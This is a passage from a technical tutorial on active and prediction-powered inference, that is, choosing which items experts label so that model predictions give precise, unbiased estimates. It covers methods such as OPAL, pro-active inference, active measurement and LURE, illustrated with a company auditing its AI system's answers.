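- q(y − θ) for labels above θ, and (1 − q)(θ − y) for labels below it, gives the q-quantile. With q = 0.95, a θ that is a minute too low costs 19 times as much as one that is a minute too high, so the best θ leaves only 5% of the labels above it.

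The correction then works on losses instead of labels:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ [ ℓ_θ(X, f(X)) + (ℓ_θ(X, Y) − ℓ_θ(X, f(X))) · ξ/π(X) ].

For any fixed θ, each item contributes its true loss on average, by the same cancellation as before. The active estimate is the θ that minimises L. With the first loss in the list, this θ is the active estimate of a mean. For linear regression, it is an ordinary least-squares fit with each item's label replaced by Δ, the item's contribution to the active estimate of a mean. For example, if an easy answer had a 1 in 32 chance of reaching an expert, and the expert finds a fault that the grader missed, the answer enters the regression with a "label" of 32.

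In large samples the estimate is approximately normal, with covariance Σ/n, where

Σ = H⁻¹ · Var( ∇ℓᶠ + (∇ℓ − ∇ℓᶠ) · ξ/π ) · H⁻¹.

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of an item's loss at the target, and ∇ℓᶠ is the same gradient with the prediction in place of the label. The gradient measures how fast the item's loss changes with each coefficient. H, the Hessian, measures how sharply the expected loss curves around its minimum. The sharper the curve, the less a given gradient shifts the estimate. The standard error of coefficient j is √(Σ_jj/n).

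### The best rule for one regression coefficient

Only the difference between the two gradients carries the weight 1/π. Let h be column j of H⁻¹. The variance of coefficient j then depends on the sampling rule only through

E[ ((∇ℓ − ∇ℓᶠ)ᵀh)² / π(X) ],

which has the same form as E[e²/π] for a mean, so the same argument gives the best rule. In linear and logistic regression, the gradients differ by (f(X) − Y) times the features, and the rule simplifies to

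π(x) ∝ e(x) · |xᵀh|.

The first factor is the expected size of the model's error. The second is the item's *leverage*, meaning how far an error of a given size on that item would move the coefficient. (Textbooks use the word for a related quantity that covers all the coefficients at once.)

With a single feature and an intercept, leverage is proportional to the item's distance from the average of the feature. Suppose the company's questions average 200 words and it wants the slope of the fault rate against length. It compares two answers:

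| | Grader's error rate | e(x) | Distance from average length | e(x) × distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard question, 220 words | 32% | 0.566 | 20 | 11.3 |
| Easy question, 600 words | 2% | 0.141 | 400 | 56.6 |

The easy answer should be five times as likely as the hard one to go to an expert, even though the grader is 16 times as likely to get the hard one wrong. The rule would never send an expert an answer to a question of exactly 200 words, because changing that answer's label moves the fitted line up or down without changing its slope.

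Because of leverage, active sampling can also help estimate a slope when the model's errors are equally likely everywhere, although it wouldn't help estimate a mean in that case. If question lengths were spread evenly over a range, the best sampling rule would cut the residual term of the slope's variance by a quarter. This may partly explain why Zrnic and Candès needed over 60% fewer labels than with uniform sampling when they estimated how income varies with age in census data.

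When the target is a quantile, a prediction error matters only if the label and the prediction fall on opposite sides of the quantile. If the 95th percentile of correction times is 40 minutes, predicting 5 minutes for an answer that takes 25 does no harm, but predicting 38 for one that takes 42 does. Kluger and Bates (2026), in *M-estimation under Two-Phase Multiwave Sampling with Applications to Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the example of crop yields, where the most informative fields to measure are those with yields near the quantile of interest. They point out that earlier theorems on adaptive labelling, including that of Zrnic and Candès, assume a smoother loss than the one for quantiles. Their own theorem does not need this assumption when labels are collected in a fixed number of waves.

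### Odds ratios

Medical and social researchers often compare two groups using an *odds ratio*. The odds of a fault are μ/(1 − μ), where μ is the fault rate. For the company, the odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 among hard answers and 0.1/0.9 = 1/9 among easy ones, so the odds ratio is 13.5.

Zrnic and Candès treat the odds ratio as a function of two means. They estimate each mean and combine the two standard errors with the *delta method*, which approximates a curved function by a straight line. For the logarithm of the odds ratio, it gives

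Var(μ̂₁)/(μ₁(1 − μ₁))² + Var(μ̂₀)/(μ₀(1 − μ₀))².

Ma and Candès object that choosing the best rule for each mean separately does not minimise this sum. In the company's case, for example, the grader's error rate is constant within each group, so the best rule for either mean is to sample uniformly within its group. That doesn't determine how to divide the 500 labels between the groups. If the company divides them by group size, experts label 400 easy answers and 100 hard ones, and the log odds ratio has a standard error of 0.249.

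Minimising the sum itself gives

π(x) ∝ e(x) / ( p_k · μ_k(1 − μ_k) )

for an item in group k, where p_k is the group's share of the pool. A small group gets more labels per item because each item makes up more of its group's average. A group with a rate near 0% or 100% also gets more, because its log odds change faster there. For the company, a hard answer should be six times as likely to be labelled as an easy one. Experts then label 200 easy answers and 300 hard ones, and the standard error falls to 0.177. A typical 95% interval for the odds ratio would run from 9.5 to 19 instead of from 8.3 to 22. The classical estimate would need about 1,110 labels to match this.

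The leverage rule already gives this answer, because the log odds ratio is the coefficient in a logistic regression of the label on a group indicator, and |xᵀh| then equals 1/(p_k · μ_k(1 − μ_k)). Zrnic and Candès didn't use the rule in their own odds-ratio experiment.

### OPAL: learning a curve from uncertainty to probability

Ma and Candès build this weighting into OPAL (Optimized Policy for Allocation of Labels), which works as follows.

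1. Compute an uncertainty score for every item, by default f(1 − f), where f is the predicted probability that the label is 1.
2. Estimate how much each item would add to the variance of the target, from training data or an initial batch of labels.
3. Write log(1/π) as a *spline*, a smooth curve made of joined polynomials, in the uncertainty score. Choose its coefficients to minimise the estimated variance within the budget, keeping every probability at or below 1.
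4. Draw the labels and compute the estimate and interval as usual.

The logarithm in step 3 makes the problem convex, so standard software can find the best curve without getting stuck at a local optimum. The smooth curve also protects against noise, because it gives items with similar scores similar probabilities. If OPAL set each item's probability separately, one bad score could produce an extreme weight.

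The paper's formula for estimating step 2 from data leaves out the group shares p_k, although the derivation includes them. If the company left them out, it would label about 364 easy answers and 136 hard ones, and its standard error would be 0.219 instead of 0.177.

The main test used CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays from Stanford. Among 19,596 records, 14% of patients under 40 and 38% of older patients had an enlarged heart, so the odds were nearly four times as high for the older group. Ma and Candès hid the diagnoses, predicted them with a pre-trained network and then revealed 10% to 20% of them. They ran 500 trials at each labelling budget. The classical estimate would have needed nearly three times as many labels to match OPAL's precision. Labelling in proportion to uncertainty was the second most precise method, and uniform sampling with predictions was third. OPAL's estimates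 and interval widths also varied least from trial to trial.

The breast-cancer test was harder. The target was the odds ratio of the triple-negative subtype between Black and White patients, and there were only 932 tissue samples, 182 of them from Black patients. The classifier was right about 80% of the time, slightly less than the 83% it would have scored by never diagnosing the subtype, and it missed many cases among Black patients. Labelling in proportion to uncertainty gave an effective sample size close to the number of labels collected, so the predictions barely improved on the classical estimate. OPAL still did better than the other methods, especially at larger budgets.

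The target in the proteomics test was the odds ratio between a chemical modification of proteins and a lack of fixed structure. Zrnic and Candès had estimated the same ratio using AlphaFold, with 20% to 25% fewer labels than uniform sampling needed. Every method that used predictions had an effective sample size at least twice its number of labels, again relative to the classical estimate. OPAL's lead was smaller than in the other tests. With fewer than about 500 labels, the coverage of both active methods' intervals sometimes fell below the nominal 90%.

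I suspect that much of OPAL's lead comes from dividing the budget well between groups. The lead was smallest where the groups were most balanced, and Ma and Candès say that a different division could have improved the older rule in the breast-cancer test, though they add that a researcher has to choose the division before seeing the results. OPAL probably also gains because its curve can supply the square root missing from the older rule's score. The missing square root also makes it harder to interpret the gains from robust sampling that Li and colleagues reported.

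### Statistics built on pairs of items

Some targets compare items with each other. AUROC, for example, compares successes with failures. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which extends the active estimate of a mean to several predictors, notes that its method does not directly cover AUROC. Statisticians call an average over pairs or larger sets of items a *U-statistic*. Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) extend active inference to these targets in *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference*.

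Their estimate averages a function k over all pairs of predictions, then corrects it with the pairs in which both items have labels:

average of k(fᵢ, fⱼ) + average of (k(Yᵢ, Yⱼ) − k(fᵢ, fⱼ)) · ξᵢξⱼ/(πᵢπⱼ).

A pair's weight is the product of its two items' weights, so it can be very large. If two easy answers each had a 1 in 32 chance of being labelled, their pair counts 1,024 times. To limit the effect of such weights, Wang and colleagues divide the correction by the sum of the weights instead of the true number of pairs, and mix 30% uniform sampling into the sampling rule.

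The best labeling rule depends on how much a prediction error changes an item's average comparison with all the others, not just on the size of the error. Suppose the target is the average income gap between two random people. If someone near the middle of the distribution earns $1,000 more than predicted, the gap to poorer people widens and the gap to richer people narrows, so the changes nearly cancel. The same error for someone at the top changes almost every gap by $1,000, which is why labels are more useful in the tails of the distribution.

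Wang and colleagues estimated this income gap from US census data and needed about 60% fewer labels than the classical estimate. They call the gap the Gini index, though that name usually means the gap divided by twice the average income. In two other tests, they needed about 20% fewer labels than the classical estimate and about 10% fewer than uniform sampling with predictions. One test measured whether patients' haemoglobin shifts around the start of anaesthesia. The other measured how well GPT-3.5 orders news articles from left to right, using *Kendall's tau*, which compares the numbers of pairs in the right and wrong order. The theory excludes targets where every item has the same average comparison, and the best sampling rule for those is still unknown.

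### When the costly value is a feature

In all these cases, the researcher knows the features and pays for labels. Sometimes a feature is the expensive part. *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling* (Kluger, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of regressing house prices on income, night-time light and road density, with the last two predicted from daytime satellite images.

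Correcting the loss can fail when a model predicts features. In least squares, replacing a predicted label with the true one changes only the slope of the loss, but replacing a predicted feature also changes its curvature. If a model predicts 3 for a feature whose true value is 1, and the item has a weight of 20, the item contributes 3² + 20 × (1² − 3²) = −151 to the curvature. With enough such items, the loss curves downwards and has no minimum.

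Kluger and colleagues correct the final estimate instead, with a method called *Predict-Then-Debias*. They fit the same regression three times:

- on the predicted features of the incomplete items, which gives a precise but biased coefficient a;
- on the true features of the fully measured items, which gives b;
- on the predicted features of those same measured items, which gives c.

The estimate is a + (b − c). The difference b − c measures the bias that the predictions cause, and a tuning factor can reduce the weight on the predictions, as in PPI++. If the researcher measured some items with higher probability than others, the fits use inverse probability weights. To get the interval, the researcher resamples the items many times and repeats the fits, which avoids the need for a new variance formula for each target. In large samples, the interval is valid however poor the predictions are,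 and with the best tuning it is no wider than one computed without them.

Kluger and colleagues drew 10,000 samples of 40,000 places each, with true features for 1,500 of the places in each sample. Estimates from the predicted features alone consistently overstated the coefficient for night-time light. Estimates from only the 1,500 complete records were right on average, but they varied so much that some were further off than the biased estimates. Predict-Then-Debias gave nearly unbiased estimates that varied less than those from the complete records. This method takes the sampling probabilities as given. Kluger and Bates add a rule for choosing them, which favours items whose influence on the coefficient would change most if predicted features replaced the true ones.

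### One labelled sample, several targets

The company can reuse its labels for any target, because it knows the probability that each answer would be chosen for labelling. The estimates stay valid as long as every answer that matters to the target had some chance of being labelled. A sample chosen only to estimate the slope against question length would not give a valid estimate of the overall fault rate, because answers to questions of average length would have had no chance of being labelled.

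A sample that gives the most precise estimate of one target can give an imprecise one of another. The table shows standard errors for three ways of dividing the company's 500 labels.

| Easy / hard labels | Overall fault rate, points | Fault rate of easy answers, points | Log odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 / 100 | 1.30 | 0.77 | 0.249 |
| 250 / 250 | 1.05 | 0.94 | 0.180 |
| 200 / 300 | 1.07 | 1.04 | 0.177 |

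Nearly the same sample works well for estimating the overall rate and the odds ratio, so either of the last two rows would suit both. The estimate of the fault rate among easy answers gets less precise as the other two estimates improve.

A simple compromise is to minimise a weighted sum of the variances. For each target t, the part that depends on the sampling rule is E[c_t(X)/π(X)], where c_t(x) is the expected squared effect of the model's error on that target. The sum has the same form, so the best rule is

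π(x) ∝ √( Σ w_t · c_t(x) ).

When a target has several coefficients, Wang and colleagues weight them equally. This can be a poor choice if the coefficients have different units, since measuring income in cents instead of dollars would change which people get surveyed. Ma and Candès suggest either a weighted sum or the determinant of the covariance matrix, which also reflects correlations between the estimates, but they leave the details to future work.

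Reporting many targets also raises the chance that at least one interval misses its target. With ten 95% intervals, that chance can be as high as 50%.

When each target has its own labelled sample, the bias correction for one target can also draw on the samples for the others. *Empirical Bayes Rebiasing* (Ling, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for problems such as estimating win rates for many pairs of language models. Subtracting a noisy estimate of the grader's bias from every win rate can add more error than it removes, so the method uses all the pairs to estimate how large the biases tend to be and shrinks each correction accordingly. If the biases are centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1 point, and each bias estimate has an independent standard error of 2 points, the best correction subtracts only a fifth of the estimated bias. The resulting intervals are shorter, but their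 coverage holds on average over the distribution of biases. For a pair on which the grader is unusually biased, a 95% interval could miss the true win rate much more than 5% of the time.

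## Labelling in sequence and updating the model

In most of the examples so far, the company fixes its grader and its sampling rule before sending the experts any answers. But labels arrive over days or weeks, and the early ones can show where the grader fails. If the first 100 verdicts show that it misses most faults in answers about tax, the company would like to retrain it and send the experts more tax answers. Updating should help most when a study starts with few labels, because the first model is then poor and its uncertainty scores may be poor too.

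The data are no longer independent, because the verdicts on earlier answers now affect both the grader's prediction for answer 3,000 and whether an expert sees it. The ordinary central limit theorem assumes independent terms, so the company needs another justification for its confidence interval.

### Why the interval still works

Suppose the answers come up in random order, numbered t = 1, …, n, and let f_t and π_t be the model and the sampling rule in use when answer t comes up. Its contribution to the estimate is

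Δ_t = f_t(X_t) + (Y_t − f_t(X_t)) · ξ_t/π_t(X_t).

Zrnic and Candès require the model f_t and the labelling rule π_t to depend only on what happened before step t. Both are then fixed given that past, so the proof for a fixed model applies to the single term Δ_t. Given the past and X_t, the labelling indicator ξ_t has mean π_t(X_t), so the prediction cancels on average and Δ_t has mean θ, the target, given the past.

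Suppose the company retrains its grader halfway through the pool, and the share of answers it flags rises from 12% to 16%. The first 5,000 contributions average 12% from the predictions plus 8 points from the corrections. The other 5,000 average 16% from the predictions plus 4 points from the corrections. Both halves centre on 20%, so the company can average them.

Each answer therefore has to keep the prediction it had when its turn came. The company cannot replace the early predictions with those from the grader it has at the end of the study, even though that grader is its best, because the grader has learned from the same labels that would be used to correct its predictions.

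The contributions are dependent but uncorrelated. Take any earlier step s. By the time step t begins, Δ_s is known, and Δ_t − θ still averages zero, so the product (Δ_s − θ)(Δ_t − θ) averages zero too. The variances therefore simply add up:

Var(θ̂) = (1/n²) Σ E[σ_t²],

where σ_t² is the variance of Δ_t given the past.

The running total of Δ_t − θ is a *martingale*, a sequence whose next change averages zero whatever has happened so far. (The bettor's wealth in a fair game is another.) A martingale version of the central limit theorem says that θ̂ is approximately normal in large samples under two conditions:

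- The average of the σ_t² settles down to a fixed number. This happens if the model and the sampling rule eventually stop changing much.
- No single contribution makes up a noticeable share of the total variance. This is roughly the *Lindeberg condition*. A minimum labelling probability takes care of it for yes-or-no labels, because it puts a limit on the size of every contribution.

The interval is then the same as before, θ̂ ± z · σ̂/√n. The theorem doesn't cover a study in which a few lucky or unlucky early labels determine whether the model ends up good or bad, because the variance then has no single limit and the first condition fails.

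Because the variances add up, improving the grader partway through helps only with the answers that remain. Suppose retraining halfway through the pool cuts the grader's error rate on hard answers from 32% to 16%, and the company always uses the best sampling rule for its current grader. Then σ_t² is 1.104 for the first 5,000 answers and 0.858 for the rest, and the standard error is 0.99 points. It would be 1.05 points without the update and 0.93 with the better grader from the start.

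Sfyraki and Wang prove a bound on the error of the sequential estimate that holds at every step and doesn't rely on large samples. They use Freedman's inequality, which limits how far a martingale can move from its starting value given its accumulated variance. With the company's pool and the original grader, the 95% bound at the end of the study is about nine standard errors, or nearly ten percentage points, either way. The bound shows that the error shrinks at the usual rate, but it is too wide for the company to want to report as an interval.

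### Label or skip

The sequential algorithm of Zrnic and Candès goes through the pool once, in a fixed order.

1. Use the current model to predict the next item's label and compute an uncertainty score.
2. Turn the score into a labelling probability, reduce it if the study is ahead of its budget, and mix the result with the uniform rule.
3. Flip a coin with that probability. Either collect the label or skip the item for good.
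4. Once B new labels have come in, fine-tune the model on them and start a new batch.
5. After the last item, average all the contributions.

If the company followed the scores alone in step 2, it could run out of money halfway through the pool, because nobody knows in advance how uncertain later versions of the model will be. Zrnic and Candès therefore spread the budget evenly. Their plan allows t · n_b/n labels by step t, and they cap the score-based probability at this number minus the number of labels already collected.

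After 2,000 answers, for instance, the company's plan allows 100 labels. If the experts have labelled 99, the ceiling for the next answer is above 100% and has no effect. If they have labelled 100, the ceiling is 5%. If they have labelled 101, the ceiling is zero, and the answer has a chance of being labelled only through mixing with the uniform rule, which makes that chance 2.5% when τ = 0.5.

If the model always reports low uncertainty, the study has the opposite problem and ends with money left over. To prevent this, the algorithm ignores the score at regular intervals and sets the labelling probability according to how far the labelling has fallen behind. In the survey experiment it did this every 100n/n_b steps, which would be every 2,000 answers for the company. These adjustments don't cause bias, because they depend only on past labelling decisions. They keep the number of labels close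 to the plan but don't guarantee an exact match.

### What updating saved

Zrnic and Candès tested the algorithm on the Pew survey with a model trained on only 10 labelled replies. They compared three methods: active inference with fine-tuning after every 100 new replies, active inference without fine-tuning, and uniform sampling without fine-tuning. They repeated the comparison 100 times. In a second test, on the relation between age and income in the Californian census data, they trained the income and error models on 100 people and fine-tuned both after every 1,000 labels.

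| Target | Labels saved against no updating | Labels saved against uniform sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of Biden's messaging | about 40% | about 30% |
| Approval of Trump's messaging | about 45% | about 35% |
| Effect of age on income | 32–40% | 20–30% |

Coverage stayed close to the nominal level. In the census test, the savings grew with the budget because income is hard to predict and the model was still improving after 10,000 training examples.

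The first two columns of savings also imply that active inference without updating did worse than uniform sampling. On the survey, it needed roughly a sixth more labels to reach the same precision.

The table doesn't show how much of the saving comes from choosing labels well and how much from having a better model, because the uniform baseline kept the original model. Sfyraki and Wang's rerun of the survey code helps separate the two, because their uniform version left the rest of the algorithm unchanged, including the fine-tuning. In that rerun, uniform sampling slightly beat the half-and-half mix. They averaged only 10 runs and the difference was small, but the result suggests that most of the saving on the survey came from better predictions. The census result may be different, because its target is a regression coefficient and the sampling rule also accounts for leverage.

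### Choosing from everything still unlabelled

A fixed order is natural when items arrive one at a time, like patients at a clinic. But the company has all 10,000 answers on file from the start. If it discovers the problem with tax answers only after going through 6,000, the sequential algorithm doesn't let it go back and label the ones it skipped.

*Pro-active inference*, Wu and colleagues' method, removes this restriction. At each step it draws one item from all the unlabelled items, with probabilities q_t that sum to 1 over them. An expert labels the item, the model learns from the label, and the next draw uses the new predictions. After 500 steps the company has exactly 500 labels.

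Each step produces its own estimate of the pool's average:

φ_t = (1/n) · [ labels collected before step t + current predictions for all other items + (Y_t − f_t(X_t))/q_t ],

where the first two terms are sums. The final estimate is the plain average of φ₁, …, φ_{n_b}.

The estimates from single steps are very inaccurate. If the company uses the best sampling ratio of 4 to 1, an easy answer has a 1 in 16,000 chance of being drawn first, and a hard one has a 1 in 4,000 chance. The starting point is 12%, based on the grader's 1,200 flags. If the grader judged the first answer drawn correctly, φ₁ stays at 12%. If the grader missed a fault in it, φ₁ rises to 52% for a hard answer and 172% for an easy one. Weighted by their probabilities, the three values average exactly 20%.

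The same holds at every later step, since q_t and f_t depend only on earlier labels. The final estimate is therefore unbiased for any number of labels, and the martingale theorem again gives an interval in large samples. Wu and colleagues assume, among other things, that some part of the pool stays unlabelled and that each remaining item's probability of being chosen is at least a fixed fraction of what it would be under uniform sampling.

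The variance of one step depends on how far the current predictions are from the true average. Because the true average is unknown, the formula uses the running estimate in its place. Early running estimates are noisy, and the noise inflates the squared distance. The formula subtracts this squared distance, so the variance estimate sometimes came out too small. The correction adds back an estimate of the excess.

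Retraining after every label is practical only for a small model. Wu and colleagues mostly used a logistic regression that they could update with a quick calculation. An update can also make a model worse, which harms both the choice of items to label and the predictions that fill in missing labels, since pro-active inference uses the model for both.

### When residuals share a sign

As with uniform sampling, drawing a fixed number of items can be more precise than flipping coins, even with a model that never changes. Consider only the uncertainty about the company's own pool, under the best sampling rule. For independent coin flips the variance is

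(E[e])²/n_b − E[e²]/n = (10.24 − 0.80) × 10⁻⁵ = 9.44 × 10⁻⁵.

For exactly 500 draws with replacement, meaning that the same answer can come up again, it is

( (E[e])² − (E[Y − f])² )/n_b = (10.24 − 1.28) × 10⁻⁵ = 8.96 × 10⁻⁵.

The last term contains the average residual, 0.08. When coin flips decide which items get labelled, a study that happens to collect 520 labels will tend to overestimate the number of missed faults, and one that collects 480 will tend to underestimate it. Fixing the number of draws removes this source of error, but it helps only if the average residual differs from zero, because otherwise a few extra labels are as likely to lower the estimate as to raise it.

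Drawing with replacement wastes some effort, however, because about 19 of the company's 500 draws would return an answer that an expert had already labelled. An earlier version of pro-active inference, designed for evaluating language models, could also draw the same item more than once, but the new version never does.

The table gives the variance around the pool average, in units of 10⁻⁵. In the last column the grader has the same error rates, but half of its errors in each group are false alarms.

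| How the company draws its answers | All errors are missed faults | Half are false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flips, 500 labels on average | 9.44 | 9.44 |
| 500 draws with replacement | 8.96 | 10.24 |
| 500 draws without replacement | about 8.3 | about 9.5 |

Switching from coin flips to pro-active inference would lower the company's standard error for its pool from 0.97 to 0.91 points. If the errors cancelled, the company would gain nothing by switching.

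Wu and colleagues prove a general version of this for an idealised case, in which both methods use the same fixed model and sample each item in proportion to the true size of its residual. The ratio of the two variances is then

Var(coin flips)/Var(pro-active) = 1/(1 − b²) · 1/(1 + η).

Here b is the sum of the residuals divided by the sum of their absolute values, and b² is averaged over the steps. The remainder η is never negative and is zero when the budget is small enough relative to the pool. If three quarters of a grader's errors were missed faults and one quarter were false alarms, b would be 0.5 and the ratio about 1.33. When all errors are in the same direction, b is 1 and pro-active inference has no variance. The company would draw only missed faults, and each draw would correct the estimate by exactly 8 points. With coin flips, the estimate would still have a standard error of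 0.22 points, because the number of labels would vary.

No real study can sample like this, and the company's actual gain of 12% in variance is a better guide to what to expect from a grader as one-sided as its own. The pattern the theorem predicts does appear in practice. In tests with ordinary uncertainty scores and regular updates, the advantage over the sequential algorithm tended to be larger on datasets where the first model's errors were mostly in one direction. An accurate model can have one-sided errors as easily as a poor one, since b measures only the direction of the errors.

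*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) describes a close relative of the method, which puts an adjustable weight λ on the predictions, much as PPI++ does.

### Counting birds

Hamilton, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Active Measurement*, also draw one item at a time without replacement and retrain the model as labels arrive, but they use the predictions only to decide what to label. Their main example is a photograph of a huge flock of tree swallows in Connecticut. A detector predicts the number of birds in each tile of the image, and a person counts the birds in tiles drawn with probability proportional to the prediction. Each step estimates the total as

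(birds counted so far) + Y_t/q_t.

If people have counted 3,000 birds and the next tile, which had a 2% chance of being drawn, contains 200, the step's estimate is 3,000 + 200/0.02 = 13,000. When the predictions are exactly proportional to the true counts, every draw gives the correct total. The circus owner who weighed Sambo could have used this by giving each of his 50 elephants a 1 in 50 chance of being drawn. If they all weighed the same, any elephant would give the correct total. After 50 labelled tiles, the estimate for the flock was 11,977 birds, plus or minus 1,076, compared with a true count of 12,486.

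This design suits counts that differ greatly between items, but it would do little for the company. If the grader gave each answer a calibrated probability p of being faulty and the company drew answers in proportion to p, the estimate would have a standard error of 1.79 points, about the same as the classical one. This rule has the same flaw as the score 2·min(p, 1 − p). The mean square of a yes-or-no label is p, so the best rule without a correction from predictions would draw answers in proportion to √p. A tile or an answer with a prediction of zero also needs some minimum probability of being drawn.

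Hamilton and colleagues go further than Wu and colleagues in how they combine the steps. Later steps use a better model and have fewer unlabelled items left to estimate, so they should get more weight. Because the steps are uncorrelated, the ideal weights are proportional to 1/variance, but the variances are unknown. If the variance from an improving model falls like t^(−y) at step t, for some unknown y between 0 and 1, weights proportional to √t keep the overall variance within 9/8 of the lowest possible, which raises the standard error by at most about 6%. Hamilton and colleagues multiply √t by a second factor for the shrinking pool, taken from work on testing models, and prove the same bound for the combination. Pro-active inference weights all steps equally, which is simpler but gives steps with a poor early model as much weight as steps with a good later one.

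### Spending the budget exactly with a fixed rule

A company that doesn't plan to update its model can get an exact number of labels in a simpler way. In *Active Hypothesis Testing under Computational Budgets*, Kuang, Gang and Xia (2025) make all the decisions with one random number. Their method lays the 10,000 answers end to end along a line, giving each a length equal to its labelling probability, so the line is 500 units long. It then marks points exactly one unit apart along the line, starting at a random position between 0 and 1, and the experts label every answer that a point lands on.

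In symbols, if S_i is the sum of the first i probabilities and U is the random starting point, answer i gets a label when

⌊S_i − U⌋ − ⌊S_{i−1} − U⌋ = 1,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Each answer still has its intended probability, so the active estimate stays unbiased, and the comb always has 500 teeth on the line.

If the company lists all the easy answers first and shuffles the order within each group, the comb picks exactly 250 easy and 250 hard ones. This fixes the number of labels in each group as well as the total, so the variance around the pool average is about 7.9 × 10⁻⁵, lower than for pro-active inference with the same fixed grader.

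Kuang and colleagues designed the method to choose which of many hypotheses deserve an expensive test, and their guarantees concern the validity of those tests. Someone using it to estimate an average has to work out the variance separately, because two neighbouring easy answers can never both get a label and the usual formula assumes independent labelling decisions. Updating the model would also cause a problem, since past decisions reveal roughly which answers will be labelled next. If the company changed its probabilities halfway through, an answer's chance of being labelled, given those decisions, would no longer match the probability used in the calculation.

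## Estimating a model's own accuracy or loss

If a faulty answer counts as a *loss* of 1 and a sound answer as a loss of 0, the company's fault rate is its AI system's average loss over the pool. Machine learning researchers call estimating such an average from few labels *active testing*. The evaluated model stays fixed, and a second model, the *surrogate*, helps choose which test items to label. The original version uses the surrogate only for this choice and leaves its predictions out of the estimate, which makes the company's estimate much less precise.

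### Active risk estimation

Sawade, Landwehr and colleagues (2010), in *Active Risk Estimation*, developed an early form of the method for cases where held-out training data cannot give a reliable estimate. For example, a model's supplier may keep the training data confidential, spammers may have changed tactics since a spam filter's training data were collected, or active learning may have skewed the labelled examples.

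Their method draws items with unequal probabilities q(x), weights each loss by 1/q(x) and divides by the sum of the weights. The division introduces a bias, but one that shrinks faster than the standard error as labels accumulate. For a loss of 0 or 1, the best rule for this estimate is

q(x) ∝ √( (1 − 2R) · r(x) + R² ),

where R is the model's overall error rate and r(x) is its probability of error on item x. For the company, R is 0.2 and r is 0.1 for easy answers and 0.6 for hard ones. A hard answer should then be twice as likely as an easy one to reach an expert, and with 500 labels the standard error is 1.70 points, compared with 1.79 for random sampling.

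R and r aren't known in advance, so Sawade and colleagues estimated both from the evaluated model's predicted probabilities. They trained a spam filter on emails received up to February 2008 and tested it on later ones, of which it misclassified 2.45%. Averaged over 1,000 repetitions, 70 actively chosen labels gave about as accurate an estimate of this error rate as 200 random ones.

When they evaluated a naive Bayes classifier, however, random sampling gave better estimates than the method did. Naive Bayes treats every feature as independent evidence and so becomes far too confident. The method seldom drew the items that the classifier was nearly certain about but got wrong.

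### The LURE weights

Sawade and colleagues drew items with replacement, which wastes draws on items that already have a label. Farquhar and colleagues solved this with the *levelled unbiased risk estimator*, or LURE ("risk" is another word for average loss). At each step t, it draws one item from those still unlabelled. If q_t is the probability of drawing that item and ℓ_t is its loss, the estimate is

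R̂ = (1/n_b) Σ v_t · ℓ_t,

v_t = 1 + (n − n_b)/(n − t) · ( 1/((n − t + 1) · q_t) − 1 ).

There are n − t + 1 items left at step t, so the fraction 1/((n − t + 1) · q_t) is the item's probability under uniform sampling divided by its actual probability. An item less likely to be drawn than under uniform sampling gets a weight above 1, and a more likely one gets a weight below 1. Suppose the company makes each hard answer four times as likely to be drawn as an easy one. An easy answer drawn first has a weight of 1.57, and a hard one 0.43.

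The factor (n − n_b)/(n − t) moves the weights towards 1 as the budget grows. If the experts label the whole pool, every weight is exactly 1 and the estimate is the plain average. The same is true under uniform sampling with any budget.

LURE is called "levelled" because it corrects a flaw in a simpler estimator from the same paper. The simpler estimator forms an unbiased estimate at every step, as active measurement does for bird counts, and averages these estimates equally. Under uniform sampling, it would count the company's first label 1.05 times and its last label 0.95 times, although there is no reason to weight them differently. LURE gives later steps slightly more weight, so that the average weight is 1 at every step. Under a mild condition on the sampling rule, this also lowers the variance.

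### Sampling by loss or by residual

With LURE, the ideal rule draws each item in proportion to its true loss, so the company would draw only from its 2,000 faulty answers. With a budget of one label, that label would have a weight of 0.2, and the estimate would be exactly 20%.

The true losses are unknown, so Kossen and colleagues sample each item with probability proportional to its expected loss under a surrogate model. With squared error, an item is more likely to be labeled when the surrogate's prediction differs from the evaluated model's or when the surrogate's uncertainty about the label is high.

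Kossen and colleagues describe expected loss as the best achievable guide when labels are noisy, but for a loss of 0 or 1 it is missing the square root, as is the score 2·min(p, 1 − p). *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* uses the root mean squared loss instead. The table shows the company's results under each rule for 500 draws with replacement, if the surrogate's error rates for both groups are correct.

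| Sampling in proportion to | Predictions in the estimate | Easy / hard labels | Standard error around the pool average, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random) | No | 400 / 100 | 1.79 |
| Expected loss | No | 200 / 300 | 1.79 |
| Root mean squared loss | No | 310 / 190 | 1.59 |
| Root mean squared residual | Yes | 250 / 250 | 0.95 |

Most of the improvement in the last row comes from the grader's predictions. Using them in the estimate with randomly drawn items would already give 1.21 points.

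The rules differ because a large loss can be easy to predict. Suppose the AI system fails every question about a new tax form and the grader flags all of those answers. Their expected loss is 1, the highest possible, so a rule based on loss would send many of them to the experts. A rule based on residuals would send other answers instead, because the residual for these is zero.

### Choosing a surrogate

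The easiest surrogate to use is the evaluated model itself, as in the spam test, but its predictions can never differ from the ones being evaluated. Kossen and colleagues tested alternatives on an image classifier trained on only 250 pictures of clothing. When they used the classifier's own uncertainty to choose labels, the estimates were worse than with random sampling. When they instead used a copy of the classifier, retrained on the test labels as they arrived, the estimates were better than with random sampling. The best surrogate was a random forest, a completely different type of model that needs less compute and made mistakes less like the classifier's.

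For classifiers trained on full-sized datasets, active testing used an ensemble of similar networks. It needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on two simpler image datasets, and about half as many on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Adding networks to the ensemble helped more than making each network bigger, and five small networks did better than one large one.

These figures are for log loss, but the savings were similar for accuracy on CIFAR-10. By the argument above, sampling by expected loss with a calibrated surrogate should save nothing when estimating accuracy, but the ensemble's probabilities were probably less extreme than the true error rates, which would have had much the same effect as taking the square root.

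### Filling in the losses

If the surrogate is good enough to predict where the losses are, it could also supply the estimate. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2022), in *Active Surrogate Estimators*, average the surrogate's expected loss g(X) over the whole pool:

R̂ = (1/n) Σ g(X).

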